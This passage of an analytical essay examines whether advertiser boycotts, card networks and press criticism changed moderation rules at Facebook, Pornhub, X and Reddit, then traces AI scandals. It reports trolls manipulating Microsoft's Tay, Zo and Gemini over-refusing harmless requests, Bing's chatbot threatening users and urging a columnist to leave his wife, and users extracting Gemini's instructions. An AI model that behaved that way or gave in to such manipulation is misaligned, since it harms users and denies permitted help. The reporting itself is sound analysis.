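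Despite the boycott, Facebook took in about $21.5 billion between July and September, 22% more than a year earlier. The company had more than nine million advertisers, and the hundred largest had supplied only 16% of its revenue in the previous quarter. Most of the others were smaller businesses, many of which depended on Facebook to find customers during the pandemic. Revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was too small to see in the total.

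Facebook fully or partly met some of the demands. It appointed a vice-president for civil rights in January 2021 and later paid an accounting firm to audit its enforcement figures. In October 2020 it banned Holocaust denial and removed groups devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Jewish organisations had campaigned against Holocaust denial for years, however, and Mark Zuckerberg cited rising antisemitic violence when he announced that ban. Facebook continued to exempt politicians from fact-checking.

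In a separate agreement with advertisers in September 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter committed to using common definitions of harmful content and developing better controls over what ads appeared beside. They made the agreement with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative that the World Federation of Advertisers, an international trade body, had launched the year before. It mostly helped brands keep their ads away from hateful content, whereas the civil rights groups had asked Facebook to remove that content.

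In July to September 2020, the quarter that began with the boycott, hate speech made up 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views on Facebook, according to the company's first estimate of its prevalence. The figure fell to 7 or 8 the next quarter, 5 or 6 in the first quarter of 2021, and 3 by the third, a drop of roughly 70% in a year. Facebook had been widening its hate speech policy, so a narrower definition can't explain the fall.

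The figures cannot show that the boycott caused the drop in prevalence. Facebook published no comparable number for the months before July 2020, so prevalence may already have been falling. The company attributed the drop to better detection and changes to how it ranked posts. If the ranking changes accounted for much of the drop, advertisers could not have used screenshots to check the source of the largest improvement.

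### Pornhub and the card networks

On 4 December 2020, The New York Times published *The Children of Pornhub*, a column by Nicholas Kristof about people whose rape or childhood abuse had appeared on the pornography site. Some had asked Pornhub to remove a video, but another user then uploaded it again. Four days later, Pornhub barred unverified users from uploading and ended most downloads. On 10 December, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site. On 14 December, Pornhub took down every video from an unverified account, reducing its collection from more than 13 million videos to about 3 million.

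The column almost certainly prompted the new upload rule, which came before the card networks acted. Their withdrawal probably led Pornhub to apply the same standard to its whole back catalogue. The rule also matched the harm better than most of YouTube's rules did, because anonymous uploading had made it easy to post a video of someone else's abuse and repost it after it was removed. But a verified user could still upload a video of a partner without the partner's consent. Mastercard partly closed this gap in 2021 by requiring adult sites to hold proof of age and consent for everyone shown.

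Neither side had good figures on how common the abuse was. In its defence, Pornhub pointed out that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found 118 cases of child abuse material on Pornhub in three years, while Facebook had reported 84 million on its own services. The comparison is misleading because Facebook had searched its services with automated tools and counted everything it found, while the charity was an outside body with limited means of searching Pornhub. Still, Facebook did not lose its card payments. The card networks were responding to a famous column about a disreputable business, and they had no ranking of sites by harm.

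When Visa and Mastercard withdrew from Pornhub, performers who had verified their identity and sold their own videos lost their card payments along with everyone else on the site. The two companies handle most card payments outside China, so Pornhub could not replace them or wait for them to return, as Facebook could with advertisers.

### How the source of revenue affects moderation

A boycott adds to the reasons that a platform already has for removing posts. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, model those reasons for a site that cares only about revenue. Each user sits somewhere between 0 (mild) and 1 (extreme). Extreme users get more out of posting, and everybody dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The site chooses a cut-off, *y*, and deletes everything above it, which drives away the people who wrote those posts. If it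 deletes too little, mild users leave instead. Its advertising revenue is

**revenue = advertising value of a user × (*y* − *x*)**

where *x* is the position of the mildest user who stays. Suppose that reading is worth 0.32 to a user who meets nothing objectionable, and that posting is worth half the user's extremeness. With no moderation, everyone below about 0.28 leaves and the site keeps 72% of its potential users. If it deletes everything above 0.8, all the mild users stay and it keeps 80%. Deleting more would only lose people.

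A subscription site's revenue also depends on how much each user will pay, and users will pay more for a feed with less to dislike. So in the model, when both kinds of site moderate, the subscription site deletes more. The advertising site may not gain from more accurate moderation software, which casts doubt on promises that better technology will solve the problem.

The model assumes that advertisers pay the same for each user whatever the site contains. Liu and colleagues contrast it with work by Madio and Quinn, in which advertisers do care and the site moderates only to please them. In that work, more objectionable content draws more users overall, so the site loses part of its audience when it removes some. This would explain why YouTube so often left a video up but withheld ads from it, since it kept the viewers and could still reassure the brands.

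### X and its advertisers

After Elon Musk bought Twitter, later renamed X, in October 2022, he cut staff, restored many banned accounts and dropped the rule against Covid-19 misinformation. X later alleged that at least 18 members of GARM stopped advertising in November and December 2022, and that dozens more cut their spending substantially. Musk refused to give way. Fortune (2026) reported that advertising revenue fell from $4.5 billion in 2022 to $2.2 billion in 2023.

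Several large advertisers, including Apple, IBM and Disney, left X in a second wave in November 2023. Musk had endorsed an antisemitic post, and the next day Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, published screenshots of ads for Apple, IBM and others beside pro-Nazi material. X replied that it had shown 5.5 billion ads that day and that fewer than 50 had run beside the posts in the report. Even if true, this did not address brands' objections to Musk's own post. At a New York Times event that month, Musk told departing advertisers, with an expletive, to go away.

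X made concessions, mostly about where ads appeared. In 2023 it gave advertisers new settings to control how close their ads came to sensitive posts and worked with outside firms that check placements, but it did not restore the rules it had dropped.

X's advertising revenue has not recovered. X earned $367 million from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, about a third of what Twitter earned in its last quarter as a public company, according to MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026). Revenue rose slightly in 2025 and then fell again, from $870 million in the first half of that year to $710 million in the first half of 2026. The company blamed the latest drop on a move to new advertising software, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business*. The timing of the first collapse suggests that the takeover caused it, though a weaker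 product and a smaller sales team may explain some of the long decline.

Musk had planned to depend less on advertisers and told investors to expect 69 million users of one subscription service alone by 2025. X's parent company had about 6.3 million paying subscribers in March 2026, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy*. X now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had $18.67 billion in revenue in 2025 and can absorb losses that might have forced Twitter to negotiate.

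### The lawsuits and the regulators

In July 2023 X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, claiming that its reports had scared advertisers away. A judge dismissed the case the following March (JURIST, *US federal judge dismisses lawsuit by X against nonprofit anti-hate speech organization*, 2024). In August 2024 X sued the WFA and several advertisers, three weeks after a Republican-led House committee accused GARM of colluding to deprive disfavoured outlets of money. The WFA closed GARM within days. X then added more companies to the suit, including Nestlé, Lego and Shell.

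Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026. She held that X had not shown the kind of injury that antitrust law covers, even if the companies had boycotted it together. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports two reasons for her ruling. X had not alleged that the boycott was meant to help a rival platform corner the market, and the advertisers had declined to buy ads on X themselves without trying to stop anyone else from buying them.

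X appealed, and in July the two sides settled. Although the federation had won in court, it announced that it would not restart GARM, which X had objected to, or set up anything similar (WFA, 2026). It did not disclose the other terms, but the prospect of more years in litigation must have influenced its decision.

By then the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had gone further than X. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three of the largest advertising agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018 through GARM and another trade group. The FTC objected to their shared "Brand Safety Floor", a minimum standard under which a site labelled as carrying misinformation risked losing all its advertising. In its view, the agencies should have competed to offer brands different standards. All three settled at once. Omnicom and IPG had accepted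 a similar order in 2025, and Havas settled in June 2026, which gave the FTC orders against all of the "Big Six" agencies.

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP from agreeing with other agencies to limit business with a publisher over its news or political commentary. WPP also can't use its own lists to steer clients' ads away from publishers because of their political viewpoints, journalistic standards or commitment to diversity. A client can still tell WPP to avoid a site for any of those reasons, but WPP can't offer that client's list to another. The order lasts ten years and applies only in the United States. WPP admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether the alleged collusion was illegal.

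The order defines political viewpoints broadly, to include those "expressed in any content or by any person". An agency that wanted to keep every client's ads off extremist videos, as brands demanded in 2017, might now ask each client to request it in writing. Large advertisers can do that easily, but smaller ones may not know they need to.

### Is the threat weaker now?

Joint boycotts have become weaker in the United States. Advertisers there have lost the body that gave them common definitions, their agencies can't replace it for political content, and a company that joins a public campaign has to consider the cost of a lawsuit, even one it would win. A single brand can still leave on its own, and Boyle's ruling favours those who do, though it is only one district court's decision. But the boycotts worked because brands left together, and arranging that is now riskier.

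Such boycotts were also less powerful than their fame suggests. YouTube gave in when a few hundred brands threatened an important market in 2017, but Facebook was barely affected by losing a thousand of its nine million advertisers. X lost about two-thirds of its advertising revenue and still did not bring back its old rules. Advertisers can make a platform lose money over its choices, but a rich enough owner can accept the loss. AI companies that put advertisements in chatbots may face the same pressure.

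Payment companies have kept more of their power. In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged them to stop serving shops that sold video games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, added a rule against content that might violate the standards of its payment processors and card networks. Itch.io, a smaller shop, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many unrelated to the complaint. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required the restrictions. Customers could not see the standards that the shops had changed their rules to meet, and it remained unclear who had decided what those standards forbade.

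## Does bad press predict rule changes?

Researchers can look beyond famous cases by taking every rule change a company made over many years and checking whether changes came sooner when the news was worse. *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance* (Marchal, Hoes and colleagues, 2024) did this for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Katzenbach, a member of the team, told other internet researchers in *New Article about 17Y of Platform Governance Changes and Media Reporting* (2024) that he believed nobody had measured the link between coverage and rule changes at this scale before.

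### Three platforms over fourteen years

The team collected stories that 26 American and British news outlets published between 2005 and the start of 2021. They kept 19,560 articles about one of the three companies that named it in the headline, and used a program to classify each article as critical or not from its opening sentences. The program's classifications matched those of human readers about 80% of the time, and random mistakes of this kind are more likely to make a real link look weaker than to create a false one. About a third of the articles were critical, and most of those criticised Facebook. Criticism increased noticeably from 2018, after newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data.

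The team tracked rule changes using the Platform Governance Archive, which keeps dated copies of the documents that platforms publish. They counted 252 changes between 2007 and early 2021, leaving out cosmetic edits. Facebook made 126 of them, Twitter 90 and YouTube 36.

To connect the two records, they used a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients go before a relapse. Here it models the time between a company's policy changes. Each change resets both the time count and a running total of critical articles to zero. The model estimates whether a company is more likely to change a policy now if it has drawn more criticism since its last change. It uses the total from a week earlier, since companies need some time to react.

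They found a hazard ratio of 1.06. The running total counts articles, so each additional critical article since the last change went with a 6% higher rate of change. These increases multiply, so ten more articles imply a rate about 79% higher:

**1.06¹⁰ ≈ 1.79**

Ten articles is not many, because the sample contains about 26 critical articles for every policy change. Facebook averaged nine changes a year. If they came at random, the chance of one in any given week would be about 16%, and a rate 79% higher would raise that to about 27%.

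The calculation assumes that everything else in the model stays the same. The other factors all pointed the other way:

| Factor, since the company's last change | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Each critical article | 1.06 |
| Each neutral or favourable article | 0.97 |
| Total news coverage | 0.98 |
| Each article about regulatory action against the company | 0.87 |
| A rival changed its policies | 0.68 |

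If ten neutral or favourable articles appeared alongside the ten critical ones, the estimated increase in rule changes would fall from 79% to about 32%, and more non-critical coverage would lower it further. Only critical coverage was associated with more rule changes.

The last two rows of the table are surprising. Articles about regulatory action were associated with fewer policy changes, even though regulators would seem to give companies a stronger reason to change than journalists do. A company under investigation may prefer to wait until it knows what the government wants. A company was also about a third less likely to change its policies if a rival had done so since the company's own last change, although companies often copy each other.

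Marchal and colleagues use the result on rivals to answer the objection that a new and unexpected event might cause both the bad press and the new policy. If so, they argue, total coverage should predict policy changes, and companies should change their policies together, because firms tend to imitate each other when they have no precedent. They found neither pattern. This answer is reasonable for events that affect the whole industry, such as a pandemic, but weaker for events that concern one company, such as the Cambridge Analytica affair, because rivals have less reason to react.

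The researchers also expected a company's profits to affect how strongly it responded, but they detected no difference. They suggest that platforms depend on public acceptance however much they earn. The test was weak, because it covered only three companies and used Alphabet's profits for YouTube, even though most of those profits came from Google's other businesses. Criticism of a company's policies also predicted changes no better than criticism in general (hazard ratio 1.05). If companies were mainly correcting the policies that journalists complained about, complaints about policies should have predicted changes better.

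The figure of 1.06 is an average, because the link between criticism and rule changes varied over time. It was strongest in the first three months after a company's last change and lasted until about week 32, after which more criticism went with fewer changes. This violates the model's assumption that the ratio stays the same however long ago the last change was. The late reversal may not mean much. Facebook's gaps between changes averaged about six weeks and YouTube's about twenty, so few lasted long enough to provide evidence, and the researchers have less confidence in that part of the estimate.

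### What the changes were about

The researchers did not examine what the changes said, which is the study's largest gap. If newspapers attacked Facebook over violent videos and the company then edited a clause about cookies, the model would count the edit as a response and reset the total of criticism to zero. The 252 changes include edits to privacy policies, terms of service and community guidelines, but the researchers did not track YouTube's community guidelines. They open their article with Twitter's decision in October 2019 to ban political advertising, but they did not track advertising policies either, so the ban would have counted only if Twitter also edited one of the documents they followed.

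Privacy policies are a particular problem because laws often force companies to rewrite them. The Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect that May, and companies throughout the industry revised their privacy policies to comply. A model based only on dates and article counts could attribute to press coverage changes that the law required. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis of a million website privacy policies, which found that the GDPR had a significant effect on them. Marchal and colleagues controlled for regulation, but they measured it by counting articles about action against a particular platform, which would largely miss a law that applied to everyone.

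Policy changes did not predict more press criticism over the following four weeks. This makes it less likely that new policies provoked the bad press rather than the other way round, but a shared cause, such as the GDPR, could still explain the link between the two.

The study therefore supports only the claim that companies edited their published policies sooner when criticism had built up. It is unknown whether they edited the right policies and whether they changed the unpublished instructions that moderators follow.

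### Which communities did Reddit sanction?

Habib and Nithyanand (2022), in *Exploring the Magnitude and Effects of Media Influence on Reddit Moderation*, studied enforcement instead of published rules. Reddit's users run their own communities, but the company can ban a community or quarantine it, which hides it from search. Between January 2015 and April 2020, Reddit banned or quarantined 535 communities, 120 of them for breaking its rule against hate and harassment. The researchers asked whether press coverage influenced which communities Reddit acted against.

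They first needed a measure of how bad each community was. They ran its posts and comments through Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic, and calculated the share that scored at least 50%. In the average sanctioned community this share was 24%. They then collected articles from major American outlets that mentioned the community before Reddit acted, and calculated:

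**media pressure = negative articles ÷ (all articles + 10)**

The ten in the formula prevents a single hostile article from producing the maximum score. A community whose only article is negative scores about 9%, while one with thirty articles, all negative, scores 75%. The score is a share rather than a count because large communities attract more articles of every kind.

The study paired each sanctioned community with one that had almost the same toxicity but that Reddit had left alone. For example, it paired r/Incels, where 28% of content was toxic, with r/terfisaslur, where 28% of content was also toxic. Media pressure averaged 5.6% among the sanctioned communities and 1.9% among their counterparts. The sanctioned communities had received 463 negative articles in total, and their counterparts had received 31.

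The paired communities differed in size, however, and reporters are more likely to notice a large community. The researchers made a second set of pairs with similar numbers of active users, and the gap was even wider (5.6% against 0.2%). But in those pairs the sanctioned communities were also four times as toxic.

### Did toxicity work through the press?

Reddit's staff might sanction toxic communities more often because they notice the toxicity themselves, or because it attracts reporters whose articles prompt the staff to act. Mediation analysis is meant to separate these two routes. Researchers first measure how strongly toxicity predicts a sanction, then add media pressure to the model. If toxicity then predicts sanctions less strongly, they attribute the difference to the route through the press.

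Using the pairs of similar size, Habib and Nithyanand estimated that each additional percentage point of toxicity raised the odds of a sanction by 8% directly and by 19% through the press. They then added complaints about the community from elsewhere on Reddit. The direct effect of toxicity was no longer statistically significant, which they took to mean that Reddit acted on toxicity only when users or the press objected. Three indirect routes remained:

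- Toxicity led other users to complain, the complaints led to press coverage, and the coverage led to a sanction (2.3% higher odds per point of toxicity).
- Toxicity led to complaints, and the complaints led to a sanction without the press (1.7%).
- Toxicity led to press coverage, which led to a sanction (1.2%).

The strongest route supports Klonick's view that press coverage works best when combined with collective action by users. Criticism on Twitter had no detectable effect, and neither did the money a community brought in through awards its members bought for each other.

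Adding the new variables also cut the estimated effect through the press, counting both routes that include it, from 19% to about 3.5%. An estimate that changes this much with the model is not a reliable measure of the effect's size. The direct effect was not significant, but there might still be a small one that 120 pairs could not detect.

Mediation analysis also assumes that nothing outside the model affects both the coverage and the sanction. Suppose members of a community track down and harass a stranger. Reporters write about it and Reddit closes the community, but the staff might have closed it without the coverage. Perspective scores the language of posts, so it would miss a politely worded post that gave out the victim's address. If reporters tend to pick the most dangerous of several equally foul-mouthed communities, press coverage will predict sanctions even at a company that ignores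 the press. Habib and Nithyanand write in their abstract that the sanctions occur because of media pressure, but they concede later that their data don't allow strong causal claims.

Only 43 of the 120 communities that Reddit sanctioned had received negative coverage before the company acted. This figure, from the study's own data, is the strongest evidence against the view that the press drove Reddit's decisions. The average of 5.6% combines those 43, which must have averaged about 16%, with 77 that scored zero. The press may still have had some influence over the 77, since an article about one community might have led Reddit to close similar ones.

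### Coverage that enlarged its targets

For the 43 communities with prior coverage, the researchers also compared the number of new contributors after the first negative article with a projection based on each community's earlier growth. Growth rose significantly in 28 of the 43, and the average increase was 412%, though a few extreme cases pull that average up. The rate rose by 3,491% in r/greatawakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, but by only 29% in r/Mr_Trump. CNN's attack on r/jailbait had also brought that forum a rush of visitors.

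Some of these communities might have grown anyway, because reporters often write about a movement as it takes off. To check, the researchers compared them with communities on similar topics that had been growing at a similar pace but had received no coverage. The communities with coverage grew significantly more. This makes it more likely that the articles drew people in, though an outside event could have attracted both reporters and new members.

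Use of the communities' distinctive vocabulary elsewhere on Reddit also rose after the coverage, by 131% on average. The change was significant in 20 of the 43 cases, and only the anti-feminist "manosphere" communities showed it consistently. Use elsewhere also rose after sanctions, by an average of 331% for communities that had received coverage and 352% for those that had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By this measure, Reddit's sanctions therefore worked no worse when they followed bad press. But any delay while Reddit waited for coverage did harm if the coverage was helping the communities to recruit.

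### A count of 321 changes

Decode Democracy, an American campaign against political deception online, made a broader count of rule changes in *All Change, No Fix* (2021). It found at least 321 policy changes at nine platforms between 1 August 2019 and 22 January 2021. Its staff searched company announcements and news reports, and included notable enforcement cases as well as new rules. Of the total, 123 changes concerned elections and other civic matters, 53 public health, and 43 violence and extremism. The rest dealt with data, users' control over what they saw, and how the platforms operated.

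The group concluded that platforms "invariably" waited for crises and public pressure. Some of its examples are persuasive. Campaigners had opposed vaccines for decades, and the American effort to develop a Covid-19 vaccine was well under way by the spring of 2020. Yet Twitter did not announce that it would remove false claims about the vaccine until 16 December, two days after the first Americans received it.

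However, the count is weak evidence about causes, because at about four changes a week some would have followed almost any event. Decode Democracy also notes that Facebook made 27 of its 33 civic changes after the Iowa caucuses of 3 February 2020, which opened the presidential primaries. But about two-thirds of the period came after that date, so Facebook would have made around 22 of the changes after it even at a steady pace. The group ran no statistical test. It was also campaigning for Congress to regulate the platforms, and its conclusion that they could not regulate themselves supported that goal.

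The method is partly circular as well, because anyone who looks for rule changes in news reports is more likely to find the ones that made news. The total also depends heavily on what counts as a change. Decode Democracy found 110 at Facebook in eighteen months, while Marchal and colleagues, who counted only substantial edits to three kinds of document, found 126 in fourteen years.

Responding to a crisis is also different from responding to a scandal. A platform that wrote rules about Covid-19 after people started dying of it was reacting to a harm that governments were measuring every day. Researchers can't tell this kind of response from a reaction to embarrassing headlines if they know only that the rules followed an event.

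### What would be better evidence?

None of these projects could vary the press coverage, so they have trouble separating the effect of the coverage from the effect of the events it described. One way around this is to look for weeks when an unrelated event crowded platforms out of the news. If companies respond to the press, a problem that surfaces during the Olympics should produce fewer rule changes than an equally serious one in a quiet week. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg used this approach to show that the US government was less likely to send relief after a foreign disaster when the Olympics competed with it for attention.

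Researchers could also record what each critical article complained about and what the next rule change addressed, then check whether the subjects matched more often than they would by chance. That would apply the test of wording to hundreds of changes instead of a few famous ones. Nobody appears to have published such a study, or to have used newer data to repeat the analysis by Marchal and colleagues or the one by Habib and Nithyanand.

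### AI companies

There appears to be no comparable study of AI companies. The closest is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which examined what companies told investors. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers matched each of 1,901 incidents of harm caused by AI systems with the filings that the companies involved made before and after it.

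Only 23 of the incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise an existing warning so that it referred to the technology, product or harm involved. In another 1,049 cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. It added the risk to its next filing or reported the incident in only 9% of those cases. Even that figure may overstate the incidents' influence, because nearly two-thirds of the additions followed incidents from 2023 and 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding many AI risks to their filings after the release of ChatGPT.

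These results can't be applied to content rules. A company may fix its chatbot without mentioning the problem to investors, as Snap did when it added safeguards to My AI. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute that change and others like it to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the filings. They did not measure how much coverage each incident received. They also had to leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

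*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) measures rule changes more directly. Of the roughly 1,060 AI incidents it covers, 10.6% led to a change in the system's design and 7.5% to a change in law or policy. The 7.5% combines new legislation with companies' internal policies, so the share of incidents that changed a company's rules must be lower. The 7.5% could also be an undercount, since a company can rewrite a system prompt without telling anyone.

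Both projects rely on public databases of AI incidents, which volunteers and researchers compile mostly from news stories. An incident that no journalist covered rarely gets in, so the databases offer few unpublicised incidents to compare with the publicised ones. The databases are also a poor measure of how much attention an incident received. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents from one of the largest, the AI Incident Database, and decided against using the number of articles filed under each incident to measure attention. A single contributor often supplies most of the articles, and one contributor reported stopping the search when new articles added nothing or time ran out.

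The database also has little information about how companies reacted. Its editors had tagged responses to 48 of the incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged reports were not official responses from the company responsible. Many described what victims, parents or legislators had done, or quoted a spokesperson who blamed someone else. Anyone repeating Marchal and colleagues' test on AI companies will have to compile records of both the news coverage and the dated rule changes largely from scratch.

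## What did Tay, Gemini and Grok change in the rules for AI output?

A few AI scandals are documented well enough to trace how the event led to the rule. The first began on 23 March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenage girl, to chat with young Americans on Twitter. Microsoft had adapted it from XiaoIce, its successful Chinese chatbot, to see whether the idea would appeal in a very different culture, according to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020).

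### Tay and its cautious successor

Tay picked up phrases from the people it talked to. It also had a "repeat after me" function that let anyone dictate a tweet, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. An organised group of trolls used both features to fill its account with racist and sexual remarks. Microsoft took Tay down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. It reappeared on 30 March, which Microsoft called an accident during testing, but misbehaved again and went offline for good.

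Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack. The attack was real, but Tay's design made it easy. Trolls from 4chan, the forum where the attack came from, also tried to corrupt Mitsuku, a rival chatbot, and failed. Mitsuku could remember what one user told it during a conversation, but a human had to approve anything it would repeat to others.

Some of Tay's tweets insulted real people, but nobody appears to have measured any harm. Brinkman and Grudin (2024) judge in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* that the trolls "were not problems for the world, but they were expensive for Microsoft". Brinkman works for Microsoft, and both had access to the records of Zo, the chatbot the company released to the American public later in 2016.

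Zo retrieved its replies from an index of more than 80 million exchanges that Microsoft had collected from public forums. Users could no longer teach it slogans, but the forums contained many offensive posts, so the index needed pruning. Microsoft also built software to check messages for listed words and phrases before Zo answered. If it found one, Zo changed the subject with a canned reply, and users who repeatedly set off the filter were temporarily blocked. Brinkman and Grudin attribute this effort to the "disastrous outcome with Tay". The list grew to more than 100,000 entries, and words with innocent meanings, such as "sausage" and "shoot", needed further analysis of their context. Staff joined the trolls' forums to learn what they would try next.

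Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reported that Zo, at its launch, would not say whether Donald Trump was racist or Hillary Clinton a crook, and refused to discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter. The filter blocked much more than politics, which a chatbot meant to amuse teenagers can defensibly avoid. A Quartz writer who tried Zo for over a year found that it answered "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy, but when she added "for being Muslim", it said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but readily made plans around church.

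This is over-refusal, in which a system turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The writer's examples show that it happened, but not how often. The trolls had attacked Jews and Muslims through Tay, so Microsoft blocked the words that Jews and Muslims use about their own lives. The examples suggest that these groups were the ones harmed by the over-refusal. Soon after Quartz asked Microsoft for comment, Zo became less abrupt about a few of the terms, so bad press may have slightly loosened the filter that it had tightened two years earlier.

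The filter also let through some of what it was meant to stop. In 2017 BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent", according to Shah's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*. Brinkman and Grudin write that keeping the guardrails up was extremely costly and harmed the mental health of employees who worked on them. Zo also used to offer a helpline link to people who wrote about suicide, but Microsoft had to withdraw it after trolls feigned distress to send emergency services to other people's homes. Microsoft kept the topic blocks, with adjustments, until it closed Zo in 2019.

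### Bing's five-question limit

Microsoft's next chatbot scandal led to a much shorter-lived rule. On 7 February 2023 the company opened a preview of a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, in its search engine Bing. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. On 16 February The New York Times published a two-hour exchange in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

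Microsoft had described the problem the day before. Its post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, said that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft gave two causes, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought it might need a tool for starting a conversation over.

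On 17 February Microsoft imposed a stricter limit on Bing Chat of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft said that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) connected the change to a run of incidents in which journalists and researchers had made the chatbot "emotional" or got it to disclose internal information.

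The limit was a third of the conversation length at which Microsoft had said trouble began. A limit of 12 or 14 would have been enough if the company had only wanted to prevent confusion, so it probably wanted a wide margin against another transcript appearing in the newspapers. Microsoft could act quickly because it could set the limit in the product without changing the model. Brinkman and Grudin note that the short limit stopped people from luring the chatbot into thorny discussions but also ended open-ended exploration.

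Users complained, and after four days Microsoft raised the limit to six turns per session and 60 per day. Microsoft's post announcing the change, *The new Bing and Edge*, described the original limit as a response to "a handful of cases". It also announced a test of settings that would let users choose a more precise or more creative tone. By 1 June the limit was 30 turns per conversation, twice the length that had caused concern in February, and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

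Nobody has shown that the conversations injured anyone. A threat from a search engine may frighten the person who receives it, but the best-known exchanges involved people who were deliberately testing the chatbot. Microsoft's limit had some merit as an emergency measure, since it took little to impose and could be relaxed in steps while the company worked on the model. Other companies were less prepared for a scandal. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) recounts that in June 2022 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, blocked GPT-4chan, a chatbot model trained on 4chan posts, although it did not yet have a content policy for such a case.

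### How the repair of one bias led to Gemini's pictures

The scandal over Google's Gemini in February 2024 began with an earlier, opposite complaint that image generators produced stereotypes. These generators learn from pictures and captions gathered from the web, and they reproduce the patterns in them. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) showed that Stable Diffusion, a freely available generator, produced pictures full of stereotypes. Journalists later showed this to a wider audience. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) quotes a 2023 Bloomberg analysis which found that in Stable Diffusion's pictures white men ran the companies and "women are rarely doctors, lawyers or judges".

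OpenAI had tried to fix this in its own generator, DALL·E 2, in July 2022. When a user asked for a picture of a person, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or sex, the system would produce a more varied set of people than before. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users in its internal tests were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The company said biased images flagged by early users had helped it design and evaluate the technique.

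The technique changed the user's prompt without changing the model. Users soon demonstrated this by entering the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and getting signs that read "black" or "female", words that OpenAI's system had apparently added to the end. Changing a prompt is far cheaper than collecting a billion better-balanced pictures and training a new model on them, but automatically added words take effect even when they don't suit the request.

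Google released image generation in Gemini at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that an AI specialist, Peter Gostev, soon got Gemini to reveal its instructions, which showed that it explicitly added different ethnicities when it rewrote a user's request. Users found that a request for German soldiers of the Second World War could return black and Asian ones, and that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for a white man. Their posts spread on X, the New York Post put the story on its cover, and Republicans in Congress joined in.

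On 22 February Google suspended all pictures of people in Gemini. The next day, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gave Google's explanation. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. It had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Together, these faults account for the false pictures and the refusals.

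Google's diversity instruction seems likely to have been partly a response to bad publicity, given how much criticism the stereotypes had drawn, but no published Google document confirms this. OpenAI's account of DALL·E 2 supports the same explanation for OpenAI. Raghavan did mention "traps" that earlier image generators had fallen into, but his examples were violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. His stated reason for variety was that Gemini had users all over the world. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* quotes the journalist John Herrman, who thought that Google also wanted to avoid bad press.

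Critics complained about AI-generated pictures of chief executives and doctors, and companies including Google wrote a correction that suited those requests. They then applied it to every request involving people, including ones that nobody had complained about. The correction overshot because it had no condition limiting when it applied. Pratyusha Kalluri, a researcher at Stanford, had told The Washington Post three months earlier that the companies were playing "whack-a-mole" and responding to whatever drew the most attention.

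### How far did the corrections overshoot?

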